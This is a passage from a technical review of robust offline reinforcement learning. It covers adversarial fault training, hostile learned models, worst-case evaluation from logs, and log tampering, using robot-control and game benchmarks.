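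ARDT's worst-case estimates are also incomplete in these tasks. Its training passes information about bad outcomes backwards from the end of the episode, and in the smaller games Tang and colleagues ran at least two iterations for each step of the game. The robot episodes last up to 1,000 steps, but training ran for 50 iterations, enough for about 25 steps at two iterations per step. The labels therefore probably combine a short-range worst case with the ordinary returns in the log. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the values propagate only partially and argue that even this makes the policy more robust.

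The comparison includes only return-conditioned methods, so it doesn't show whether ARDT beats a value-based method such as IQL or an offline method designed for robustness. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that robust methods beat standard ones on average, though both got much worse as disturbances grew.

### Practising with faults after offline training

If the log lacks the right data, one remedy is to train the policy with faults before deploying it. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) trained a policy on the expert log with TD3+BC and searched for faults that harmed its performance. They then trained it in the simulator for a million steps, with some of these faults present part of the time. For this stage, they dropped the penalty for departing from recorded actions.

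The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Each cell gives the score without a fault, then the score under attack.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch, with adversarial faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Offline, then practice without faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
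| Offline, then practice with random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Offline, then practice with adversarial faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Training with adversarial faults gave the highest score under attack on every robot. The offline stage also helped. Policies that learned from scratch did worse on all three robots, and on HalfCheetah and Ant they hadn't learned to walk well even without a fault.

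However, the faults in the final test came from a new search against the policy as it was before fine-tuning. A fault that harms the old policy may be far from the worst one for the new policy. In the table, practice without any faults already provides two thirds of the improvement on HalfCheetah and almost half on Ant. Some of this improvement may be real robustness, but some may occur only because the gait changed and the old attack no longer fits it. Repeating the search against each fine-tuned policy would give a tighter bound on its worst case.

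Ayabe and colleagues also found that practice against one kind of attack can make a policy more vulnerable to another. They built a second attacker that chooses a new disturbance at every step, using the policy's own value network to estimate which one would do the most harm. The offline Ant policy scores 72.1 against this attacker. Three million steps of practice with fixed faults raise the policy's score against those faults from −21.0 to 118.5, but lower its score against the step-by-step attacker to 49.6. Practice against the step-by-step attacker works better for Ant, with scores of 97.1 against that attacker and 103.1 against fixed faults. On HalfCheetah, the same training lowers the score without a fault from 96.6 to 70.1.

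The test that produced the 72.1 is misleading, because an attacker that can choose a new disturbance at every step could also choose the same one every time, which would bring the offline Ant policy down to −21.0. The step-by-step attacker does much less damage despite its greater freedom, presumably because the value network's estimates poorly predict which disturbances harm the robot.

The paper also proposes adjusting how often faults occur. An adaptive schedule makes them more frequent while performance improves and less frequent when it declines. After three million steps, this schedule gives about the same scores under attack as one that raises the frequency steadily, and better scores without faults. On Hopper without faults, the adaptive schedule scores 97.5 and the steady one 76.5. But the adaptive policy had scored 75.0 a million steps earlier, so I wouldn't put much weight on the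 final gap for that robot.

Starting from an IQL policy also works, so the benefit isn't limited to TD3+BC. However, practice takes a million steps or more with faulty motors, which is feasible in a simulator but could wreck a real robot. Ayabe and colleagues also note that the faults they simulate are constant within an episode and proportional to the command. They write that the framework can't handle delays or motors that hit their limits, which behave differently, without reformulation.

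### Does staying close to the log prevent compensation?

Ayabe and colleagues argue that offline policies are weak because conservative methods keep them near the recorded actions, while compensating for a fault requires unusual ones. In the example with the weakened motor, the policy has to command 0.86. If the recorded actions in that state cluster around 0.6, the penalty in TD3+BC, which grows with the square of the distance from the recorded actions, pulls the policy back toward 0.6.

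According to their lemma, if performing well under the fault requires, in some states, actions further from the behaviour policy than the method allows, then the method can't generally be expected to learn those actions from the log. This is close to being true by definition. How often compensating for a fault really requires such actions matters more, but the paper doesn't measure it. Its introduction calls conservative offline learning and robustness to disturbed actions "incompatible", but its discussion of the lemma allows that robustness may still be achievable offline if the log already covers the compensating actions. The discussion also gives reasons to think that adversarial faults usually require rare actions.

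The proof sketch's claim that a log without faults provides "no supervision signal for perturbed outcomes" seems too strong to me. These faults change only how much force the motor delivers, and a given force still has the same effect. If the log contains forces of 0.42, 0.6 and 0.78 in similar states, it shows the effect of a command of 0.6 with the motor at 70%, 100% or 130% strength. A learner given the possible range of faults could use those entries to find the command with the best worst case. Rarely recorded forces would get low estimates, as in Cui and Du's algorithm for games, so the method could combine pessimism with robustness.

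The conflict is therefore narrower than the paper's introduction suggests. It arises when a method penalises unusual commands and assumes that the robot will execute them exactly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that methods such as BCQ and IQL already solve a kind of worst-case problem, in which every unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward. That doesn't protect against a fault that changes a recorded command into a force the data don't cover.

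Ayabe and colleagues also tested the conflict by keeping the TD3+BC penalty during adversarial fine-tuning. Learning was slower, but the final scores were only slightly lower. This suggests that the lack of experience with faults was a bigger obstacle than the penalty. But the test may be too lenient. The penalty normally measures distance from the actions in the current training data, and for Hopper the fine-tuning data contained nothing from the original log. If the penalty worked that way here, it held the policy near its own recent actions, which already included attempts to compensate.

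Papers on fine-tuning without an adversary also describe both drawbacks and benefits of conservative training. In controlled tests with Conservative Q-Learning, *ANCHOR* (2026) found that keeping the conservative term during online fine-tuning can limit final performance, while removing the old log from the training data often causes a sharp initial drop in performance. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a position paper, warns that strongly conservative training may leave too few actions to search during later adaptation, but accepts that moderate conservatism may still be necessary.

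## Experiments with methods that train against an imagined adversary

Training with faulty motors made simulated robots more robust, but it required at least a million simulator steps. A learner that has only logged data can instead construct an adversary from that data and train against it. These methods differ in what the adversary controls and, above all, in what it may do where there are no data.

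### A model that turns hostile where data are scarce

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use a learned model of the dynamics as the adversary. Their method, RAMBO, works as follows.

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, and keep the five that do best on entries held back from training.
2. Start from recorded states and run the policy in the model for two or five steps. Add these invented steps to the training data.
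3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, using recorded and invented steps in equal parts.
4. Adjust the model to reduce

$$\lambda V-\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 2,000 times in all.

Here T̂ is the model, V is the policy's value in that model, and λ is a small weight, usually 0.0003. The first term rewards the model for making bad outcomes more likely, and the second penalises it for fitting the logged data less well.

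The second term is an average over the whole log, so lying about a rare action costs the model little. Suppose an action succeeds in 90% of recorded tries, success is worth 1, and the policy always takes this action. Minimising the loss with λ = 0.0003 gives these success rates for a log of a million entries:

| Tries in the log | Success rate in the hostile model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |
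| 100 | 0.29 |
| none | 0 |

A real network can't set each rate separately, so its predictions stay fairly realistic near the recorded data. The method places no restriction on the model farther from that data.

RAMBO protects against missing data but hardly at all against changed dynamics, because its adversarial model must still reproduce transitions that are common in the log. Likewise, if the opponent in the log played weakly and its moves were recorded only through their effect on the next state, the adversarial model mostly reproduces that weak play.

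Rigter and colleagues tested the method in unaltered simulators, so their results also concern missing data. On twelve logs from three walking robots, RAMBO scored 826 in total, compared with 694 when they switched off the hostile updates. But they ran three settings for each log and reported the best one. On four logs, the best setting had λ = 0, meaning no adversary. When they chose the setting without access to the simulator, the total fell to 786. The best competing method scored 773, and the standard deviation of RAMBO's total was 40.

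### A policy that anticipates the model

In RAMBO, the policy and the model take turns, and each treats the other as fixed. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy take the model's reaction into account. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ\*(θ) for the hostile model's response to them, the policy follows the full derivative

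$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^{*}}{d\theta},$$

whereas RAMBO uses only the first term. The method, ROMB, also replaces the fixed weight λ with an explicit limit. Averaged over the log, the KL divergence between the best-fitting model and the hostile one may be at most ε. A multiplier on the fitting term rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

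The limit is an average over recorded states and actions, so, as in RAMBO, it doesn't constrain the model elsewhere. A larger ε also lets the model depart from the log where data are plentiful, which RAMBO mostly doesn't allow. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that ε should grow with the disturbance expected in use. The kind of departure is still limited, because each network predicts a single normal distribution. The adversary can shift or widen that distribution, but can't make it represent a 1% chance that a part breaks.

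In an ablation on one log, updating the policy and the model in turn gave the lowest return, and the full method gave by far the highest. The paper concludes that the policy benefits from anticipating how the limit will bind. That explanation is doubtful, because the second term is zero once the model has reached the worst point within its limit. A slight change in the policy moves the worst model along the edge of the limit, and if that move could change the return to first order, the model wouldn't have been at the worst point. The second term can therefore help only while the model hasn't reached the worst point for the current policy.

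The main tests add random noise to every state change, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that change. The table gives scores averaged over nine logs, on the scale where an expert scores 100. MOBILE and CQL are standard methods that don't use a hostile model.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMB | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL (described below) | 89.5 | 78.7 |
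| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMB scores highest with noise, but the noise is random, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case. Training against an adversarial model also doesn't guarantee stability, since CQL, which has no such model, loses less than RAMBO. The size of the drops is uncertain because Chen, Xu and colleagues took the other methods' noise-free scores from a public repository, and part of each drop may come from differences in training. For instance, on the medium dataset for Walker2D, RAMBO scored 86.9 in its own paper and 13.7 here, while on HalfCheetah it scored 77.6 and 78.1.

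The paper also tested control of a simulated fusion reactor, where chance affects every step. ROMB's average tracking error was 47, compared with 68 for CQL and 168 for RAMBO.

### Worst-case values and false readings

RFQI doesn't invent any transitions. It changes the value that the learner assigns to recorded ones. As Chen, Hu and colleagues describe it in *RobustRLlib*, it takes the worst case over a total variation set of radius ρ around the recorded transitions. For such a set, the value of a recorded action is

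$$r+\gamma\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[\min(V(s'),\eta)\big]-\rho\,(\eta-V_{\min})\Big\}.$$

η caps the value of good outcomes, and searching over η replaces searching over all dynamics in the set. For the action that succeeds 90% of the time, a radius of 0.2 again gives 0.7.

This adversary can redirect a share ρ of each recorded outcome to the worst state, whether or not the log contains that state. The learner therefore needs a value for the worst state, V_min, and usually gets it by assuming that there are fail-states worth 0. The learner deals with actions missing from the log without using the adversary, by considering only actions similar to recorded ones.

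A large radius sharply reduces the weight of future rewards in planning. If the next state is certain and V_min is 0, the worst case multiplies that state's value by 1 − ρ at every step. *RobustRLlib* uses ρ = 0.5 for Hopper. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps ahead then counts for less than a thousandth of its value, compared with 90% when ρ = 0. If the radius in the noise tests was similar, this could be one reason RFQI did poorly there, averaging 31 over twelve logs while ROMB averaged 78.

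RORL prepares for false readings of the state. Its training has three parts.

1. Around each recorded state, sample 10 or 20 slightly different states.
2. Penalise the policy and the value networks if their outputs at these states differ much from their outputs at the recorded one.
3. Lower the values at the sampled states according to how much ten value networks disagree about them.

Smoothing alone would spread high values to states missing from the data, and the third part counteracts this. *RORL* (2022) reports considerable robustness to several types of attack on the observed state. It names slow computation, caused by the search for damaging states, as the main limitation.

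RORL's adversary can perturb an observation only within a small neighbourhood of a recorded state. It can't change how the state evolves, so it never moves the robot to distant states that the dataset doesn't cover. If the surface becomes slippery, any benefit from RORL is a by-product of its smoother policy.

### Never worse than a reference policy

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a different guarantee. Many organisations already have a working policy, such as a hand-written driving rule, and mainly want its replacement not to be worse. Their method, ARMOR, trains against a hostile model that fits the log, but the model lowers the learner's advantage over a reference policy instead of its return:

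$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The set 𝓜_α contains every model whose fit to the log is within α of the best fit.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the learner outputs the reference policy itself, the difference is 0 in every model, so the best policy's worst-case difference is at least 0. If the true dynamics are in the set, the learned policy therefore earns at least as much as the reference in the real environment.

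This requires that the learner's model class contain the true dynamics, that α be large enough to keep them in the set, and that the learner be able to query and represent the reference policy. The log doesn't have to cover the reference policy. To also compete with the best policy that the log covers, ARMOR needs a well-chosen α and a log that covers the reference policy.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log contains only trips to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. A standard pessimistic method goes left because the only reward in the data is there. ARMOR goes right because some model that fits the log has a large reward on the right, and in that model a policy that goes left does far worse than the reference. Where the log has no data,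 the adversary can choose a model in which the reference succeeds and any other choice fails, so copying the reference is safest.

The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the log, including the behaviour adversary. Suppose the reference policy takes an action that always gives a reward of 1, while another action gives 2 against the behaviour adversary and 0 against a stronger one. If the log covers both actions, ARMOR picks the second and so does worse than the reference policy against the stronger adversary.

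The proof would extend to stronger adversaries if 𝓜_α contained all the dynamics they could produce. The learned policy would then be at least as good as the reference under each of these dynamics, so its worst-case return would be at least as high. But 𝓜_α contains only models that fit the recorded play. The practical version of ARMOR also solves the problem only approximately, with neural networks and a penalty instead of the strict limit.

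### Twenty algorithms under the same disturbances

The main comparison in *RobustRLlib*, published in October 2026, covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard. Twelve are offline methods, including RAMBO, ROMB, RFQI and RORL but not ARMOR. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and tested the policies in 220 altered settings, half for online methods and half for offline ones. For the walking robots, the mildest settings change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

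Robust methods lead standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. These figures pool online and offline methods, and they also reflect the quality of the learning algorithm underneath each robust method. An appendix separates out the second effect by comparing methods with their own base algorithms:

| Group | Methods compared | Gain over base | 95% interval |
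|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 3 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 2 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, changed data | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 3 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

Offline gains over the base algorithm are small, and only one of the three is clearly above zero. The table includes ROMB, one of the three methods in the last row, but leaves out RAMBO, RFQI and RORL because they had no matching base algorithm. We can therefore conclude little from these gains about most of the designs described above.

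The library's versions also differ from the published ones. The ROMB settings turn off the term that accounts for the model's response, and RAMBO ran on Walker2D with an adversary weight of 0, so its model was not adversarial there.

Only four of the 110 offline settings involve an adversary, all in a maze task. These adversaries follow fixed rules, such as rotating the direction of each movement by a set angle or removing part of the motion toward the goal, and don't search for the most damaging disturbance. A second set of tests on Hopper adds a gradient attack on the observed state, but that attack searches for the reading that changes the policy's action most, which may not be the one that lowers the return most. The scores are averages over settings, so they are further from the worst case than the results of the fault search by Ayabe and colleagues.

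Even random disturbances greatly reduce performance when several occur together. In one test on Hopper, friction, mass and motor strength vary at random, shoves hit the torso, noise disturbs the motors and commands arrive one or two steps late. In a second test, a robot arm pushes an object under similar combinations of disturbances. RORL, which Chen, Hu and colleagues chose as the strongest offline method, falls below half its normal score in both tests, as does the strongest online method. An adversary that could pick the worst combination from the same ranges would do at least as much damage.

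### Are the logs or the methods to blame?

Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small offline gains. The logs may not cover the test conditions, and conservative updates may prevent the policy from adapting.

The first explanation fits the design of the benchmark. The offline methods trained on logs from unaltered environments, which don't show how a robot moves under different gravity. The online method DR-SAC trained its walking robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%, the same range as the mildest tests. However, the three online methods in the first row of the table gained 5.5 points as a group, even though two of them trained without altered physics. Those two trained for about five million steps and their base algorithm for two million, so longer training may account for some of the gain.

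The second explanation has less support. All five offline methods in the table build on IQL, so the comparison doesn't include a less conservative alternative. When Ayabe and colleagues kept a conservative penalty during practice with faults, the final scores were only slightly lower, although their test may have been too easy.

The difference itself is also uncertain, because the intervals for online and offline gains overlap and adding one more method could noticeably change one or two of the groups. Training the same offline method on two logs of equal length, one recorded under varied gravity, would test the first explanation.

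### Enlarging the log

If missing data are the main problem, inventing more data might help. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, create new entries between neighbouring recorded ones. For each entry, their method finds the most similar state, either one step earlier or later or anywhere in the log. It then moves the state, action, reward and next state a small fraction α of the way toward the neighbour:

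$$s^{*}=s+\alpha\,(\tilde s-s).$$

The fraction is random and never exceeds 0.2. Training uses original and synthetic entries in equal parts.

Gao and colleagues tested this on twelve logs cut to 10% of their length. Adding the synthetic entries raised the total score of the offline method ANQ from 530 to 621, compared with 850 for the full logs, and so made up for about 28% of the loss. When they mixed random pairs of entries instead, the score fell to 383, presumably because a point halfway between two unrelated postures may not be physically possible.

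The gains are smaller against an adversary. Gao and colleagues attacked an IQL policy for HalfCheetah by changing each state reading by up to 0.025, using the policy's gradients to choose the direction. Without an attack, the policy scores 87 when trained on the original log and 88 when trained on the enlarged one. Under the most damaging of three 15-step attacks, the scores are 6 and 12, and a 30-step version of that attack lowers them to 4 and 9. The enlarged log roughly doubles the score under attack, but the policy still loses about 90% of its score.

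Adding new entries between existing ones can smooth a policy, but it can't show what happens under conditions that nobody recorded. Gao and colleagues also expect little benefit when the log already has good coverage. The method doesn't apply to board games, because there is no position halfway between two others.

Two methods in *RobustRLlib* generate five-step futures instead. One of them, PLR-PVL, trains three generators and, for each recorded state, learns from the one whose future has the largest "positive value loss". Chen, Hu and colleagues describe this as a search for adverse futures. By the usual sign convention, though, a positive value means the future turned out better than the value network predicted, so the printed formula selects favourable futures.

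Borrowed data can contain information that synthetic data lack. Records of the same robot on other surfaces, or of a similar robot with weaker motors, show the real effects of different dynamics. To help against an adversary, each entry has to be labeled with the conditions it came from. Without labels, the learner sees only an average over the surfaces and can't find the worst one, just as when a log omits an opponent's replies. Even labeled records don't show how an action would do on a surface that none of them covers.

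## What a log can reveal about the worst case before deployment

Most of the tests described so far needed a simulator or the real rules of a game. Even papers on offline learning use the environment to measure how exploitable their policies are. *Mean-Field Diffuser*, for example, trains each of its three attackers on 50,000 new episodes. Someone who has only a log must estimate the worst case from recorded play.

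### Estimating a return from someone else's play

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's return from data that another policy produced. The *direct method* fits a model to the log and calculates the new policy's return in that model, so any error in the model carries over to the estimate.

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded rewards instead. Let π and π̄ be the protagonist and adversary to be evaluated, and let β and β̄ be the pair that produced the log. In a one-shot game, an entry with actions a and ā gets the weight

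$$w=\frac{\pi(a)\,\bar\pi(\bar a)}{\beta(a)\,\bar\beta(\bar a)}.$$

If the adversary in the log made some reply 10% of the time and the new adversary always makes it, entries with that reply get a weight of ten in the estimate and all others get a weight of zero. The weights multiply over an episode, so after five such steps, about one episode in 100,000 has a weight of 100,000 and the rest have a weight of zero.

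A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\hat J(\pi,\bar\pi)=\sum_{a,\bar a}\pi(a)\,\bar\pi(\bar a)\,\hat Q(a,\bar a)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(a_i,\bar a_i)\big).$$

Here Q̂ is the model's payoff estimate and r_i is the reward in entry i. The result is accurate if either the model or the weights are accurate. But if the log lacks a reply, it has no data to correct the model's estimate of that reply's payoff.

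### From one opponent to the worst one

An estimate against one particular opponent is of little use if nobody knows who the next opponent will be, as Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, point out. They apply the doubly robust estimator to every opponent in a chosen class Π̄ and take the most damaging one. The protagonist's estimated worst-case return is then

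$$\min_{\bar\pi\in\bar\Pi}\hat J(\pi,\bar\pi).$$

The same calculation for the other player gives that player's estimated worst-case return. The negative of their sum estimates the duality gap, which Abe and Kaneko call exploitability. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√n. But if the policy class leaves out the best reply, the estimate converges to a worst case that is too mild.

The theorem requires a finite C such that no pair of policies in the chosen classes picks any combination of actions more than C times as often as the behaviour pair does. If the classes contain all policies, the log has to cover every combination. In a one-shot game with ten actions per player, that is 100 combinations, compared with 19 for unilateral coverage. Ten would be enough to evaluate one protagonist that always plays the same action, because the calculation uses only that action against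 each reply.

Abe and Kaneko tested the estimators on two versions of rock-paper-scissors. After 1,000 recorded games of the ordinary version, importance sampling was off by 0.044, while the doubly robust estimate was almost exact because the payoffs involve no chance and a model can learn them almost perfectly.

The second version has two rounds, and the result of the first determines the payoffs in the second. The typical error in this version was 9.0 after 250 games and 4.3 after 1,000. Its larger payoffs account for part of the difference from the first version. For comparison, one of the behaviour pairs in this game had an exploitability of 39.6. When Abe and Kaneko used 250 games to select the least exploitable pair from a set of candidates, the pair selected with the best estimator had an exploitability of 19.4. The candidates were mixtures of a near-optimal policy with always playing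 rock or always playing paper, and the search for damaging opponents covered only those mixtures.

They also selected policies for a small soccer game on a grid. Calculating the true exploitability was too difficult there, so they reported win rates between the selected policies. Those rates help rank the estimators but reveal little about the worst case.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

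As with single actions, choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high by luck. If ten policies all have a true worst-case return of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average. A lower confidence bound that holds for all candidates at once guards against this.

Such a bound should also be no lower than necessary, since a bound of zero is always safe when returns can't be negative. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) derives the best possible bound for a policy's long-run average reward in a problem with finitely many states and actions. The method needs only one unbroken record of T steps. The behaviour policy can be unknown, provided that it tries every action in every state, but the rewards must be known.

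Their method is *distributionally robust evaluation*, which takes the lowest reward over all dynamics that are reasonably consistent with the log:

$$\min_{P}\Big\{R_\pi(P)\;:\;\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

R_π(P) is the average reward of policy π under the dynamics P, P̂ contains the recorded frequencies of next states, and μ̂(s,a) is the share of the log with state s and action a. The probability that the true reward is below this lower bound shrinks roughly as e^(−ρT). Li and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity condition, this bound is the highest for every log among bounds that use the same frequencies and whose failure probability shrinks at least this fast.

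The KL divergence here has the log's frequencies as its first argument, whereas Shi and Chi's uncertainty set has them as the second. Putting them first allows the worst case to include events that never happened in the log, as long as they are on the list of possible states. With ρ = 0.05, if an action that has never failed makes up the whole log, its worst-case failure rate can be up to 4.9%. If it makes up 1% of the log, the rate can be as high as 99%. If the action is missing from the log, the log places no limit on the rate.

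The limit ρ applies to the sum over all states and actions, so the dynamics can't be this bad for every state and action at once. This makes the bound less conservative but harder to compute. The general problem is NP-hard, and the paper's algorithm takes exponential time in the numbers of states and actions, though the paper reports that it works well in practice.

The guarantee for a log of fixed length is much weaker than the long-run result. With 20 states and three actions, the theorem gives no guarantee for a million-step log unless ρ is above about 0.05. For 10,000 steps, ρ would have to exceed 3.3. With ρ that large, an action could fail 96% of the time even if it makes up the whole log and never failed there.

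The bound applies to one policy in one fixed environment. If the log records the adversary's replies, an evaluator can treat each reply as part of the action, calculate the bound for every possible adversary and take the lowest. Another theorem in the paper holds simultaneously for all policies that give every action some minimum probability, so the lowest value should be a valid lower bound on the worst-case return against adversaries that meet this condition. The paper doesn't address whether it would still be the tightest such bound.

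### How one missing reply widens the interval

In the earlier example, the action succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which of three replies the adversary makes, and success is worth 1. The log contains each of the first two replies 1,000 times. The table compares the lowest recorded average with a pessimistic bound, which subtracts a margin of √(log(60)/(2n)) from the average for a reply seen n times. With this margin, all three lower bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. For simplicity, the recorded averages equal the true probabilities.

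| Times the third reply appears | In-sample estimate | Pessimistic bound | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A sharper formula for success rates would raise the bound in the third row to about 0.11, but no formula can raise the bound in the last row. The true worst case there could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and recording the first two replies a million times each would not narrow that range. The in-sample estimate also rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when the most damaging reply is missing from the log, so the missing data make the policy look safer.

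*Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) proves a similar result for three-player games. Its example uses two games that produce identical logs, in which one player never takes one of its two actions. Switching to that action would yield 0.50 on average in one game and 0.55 in the other. Any test for telling the games apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The method gives no answer when relevant data are missing. It fits several payoff models to half of the log and calculates a recommended way of playing for each. It then lists the cases in which everyone follows a recommendation or one player switches to a fixed action. If the log can't contain one of these cases, or if estimates from the other half aren't precise enough, the method abstains. Otherwise it selects a model and gives an upper bound on what any player could gain by switching.

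In tests on generated games, the method returned no bound in any of the 61,440 cases in which an action was missing. This was guaranteed, because its inputs include how likely each combination was to enter the log. It returned a bound in 92% of the other 184,320 cases. The bounds were loose, with a median of about 0.27 in games whose payoffs all lie between 0.22 and 0.78, and none was 0.05 or lower. The true gain was typically about 28% of the bound. The bounds and gains measure the incentive to switch, not how much a hostile opponent could take from the protagonist.

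Even this is rarely possible in large games. Nguyen and Wellman write that it is generally infeasible to verify from a log that a proposed solution is an equilibrium. In their bargaining game, payoff predictions tended to be less accurate where several learned models disagreed more, so disagreement was a useful warning sign. But it doesn't provide a bound, since models trained on the same log can agree on a wrong prediction for a reply that the log doesn't contain.

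### If the log omits the adversary's actions

The methods for games all require a record of the adversary's actions. Liu and colleagues call it standard to assume that the log contains the full state and both players' actions. But a driver's or trader's own log may record only outcomes.

Such a log still contains some information about the worst case if the evaluator knows the minimum frequency of each adversary reply. Suppose an action succeeded in 90% of tries and the adversary made every possible reply at least 20% of the time. Even if all the failures came from one reply, that reply caused a failure in at most half of its uses, so the worst-case success rate is at least 50%. If the known minimum is only 10%, one reply may have caused a failure every time, and the worst-case success rate could be 0. Without a known minimum, the average does not limit how bad the worst case could be, however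 long the log is.

### If the adversary changes

An estimate of the return against the behaviour adversary can become outdated as soon as opponents react to the new policy. An estimate of the worst-case return stays useful for longer, because it is computed for an adversary who already knows the policy and replies as well as possible. If the policy and the rules stay fixed, an opponent who learns between episodes can't push the expected return below the true worst case.

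This protection ends when the adversary finds a new move, gains new information or changes the environment. A similar problem arises when the adversary's replies are missing from the log, because the evaluator then sees the adversary only as part of the dynamics. Li and colleagues note that ordinary off-policy evaluation assumes the dynamics are the same in deployment as in the data. Their own guarantee also concerns the dynamics that produced the log. A larger ρ would make the bound more cautious, but the evaluator can't tell from the log how much larger ρ should be.

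Retraining on data collected during deployment adds a further risk. The adversary's actions become part of the next log, so it may play badly on purpose to keep its best replies out of the data used to train or evaluate the next policy.

### If someone has tampered with the log

Pessimistic confidence bounds protect against missing entries but not false ones, because they assume that the entries are genuine. In the example with three replies, suppose that the damaging reply appears ten times among 2,010 entries. Deleting those ten entries raises the in-sample estimate from 0.40 to 0.60, but the pessimistic bound stays at 0. Changing all ten outcomes to successes, which alters only 0.5% of the log, raises the pessimistic bound to 0.55, above the true worst case of 0.40.

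*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* studies how much damage is unavoidable when an attacker can inspect the log and replace a share ε of its entries. In games whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, no algorithm can guarantee a duality gap smaller than the order of Hdε, where H is the number of steps. A longer log doesn't lower this limit if ε stays the same. The paper's robust algorithms come close to the limit when the log still has good coverage after the tampering. If only the original log had good coverage, the guarantee generally depends on √ε instead of ε. When 1% of the entries are corrupted, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1.

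Tampering can also target coverage directly. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made small changes to the parts of a log that showed rare sequences of decisions. Altering 1% of the data reduced the trained agent's performance by 90%, and existing detection methods could miss the changes. These experiments had no test-time adversary, but rare sequences would matter at least as much with one, because a log of play against a weak adversary rarely shows damaging replies.

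### Field evidence

All the experiments in this section used constructed games, simulations or standard test problems. Liu and colleagues name auctions, procurement and logistics as areas where a platform might hold suitable logs, and the paper on corrupted logs mentions autonomous driving and healthcare, but these are motivating examples, not field tests.

An auction platform could check a bound against its own history. It would choose a bidding policy that it had used for a year, calculate the bound for that policy from the previous year's log, and compare the bound with the policy's average return. If the return fell below the bound by more than chance could explain, one of the assumptions must have failed, perhaps because rival bidders found a new move. A return above the bound would be much weaker evidence that the assumptions held, because the rivals may not have found their best replies.
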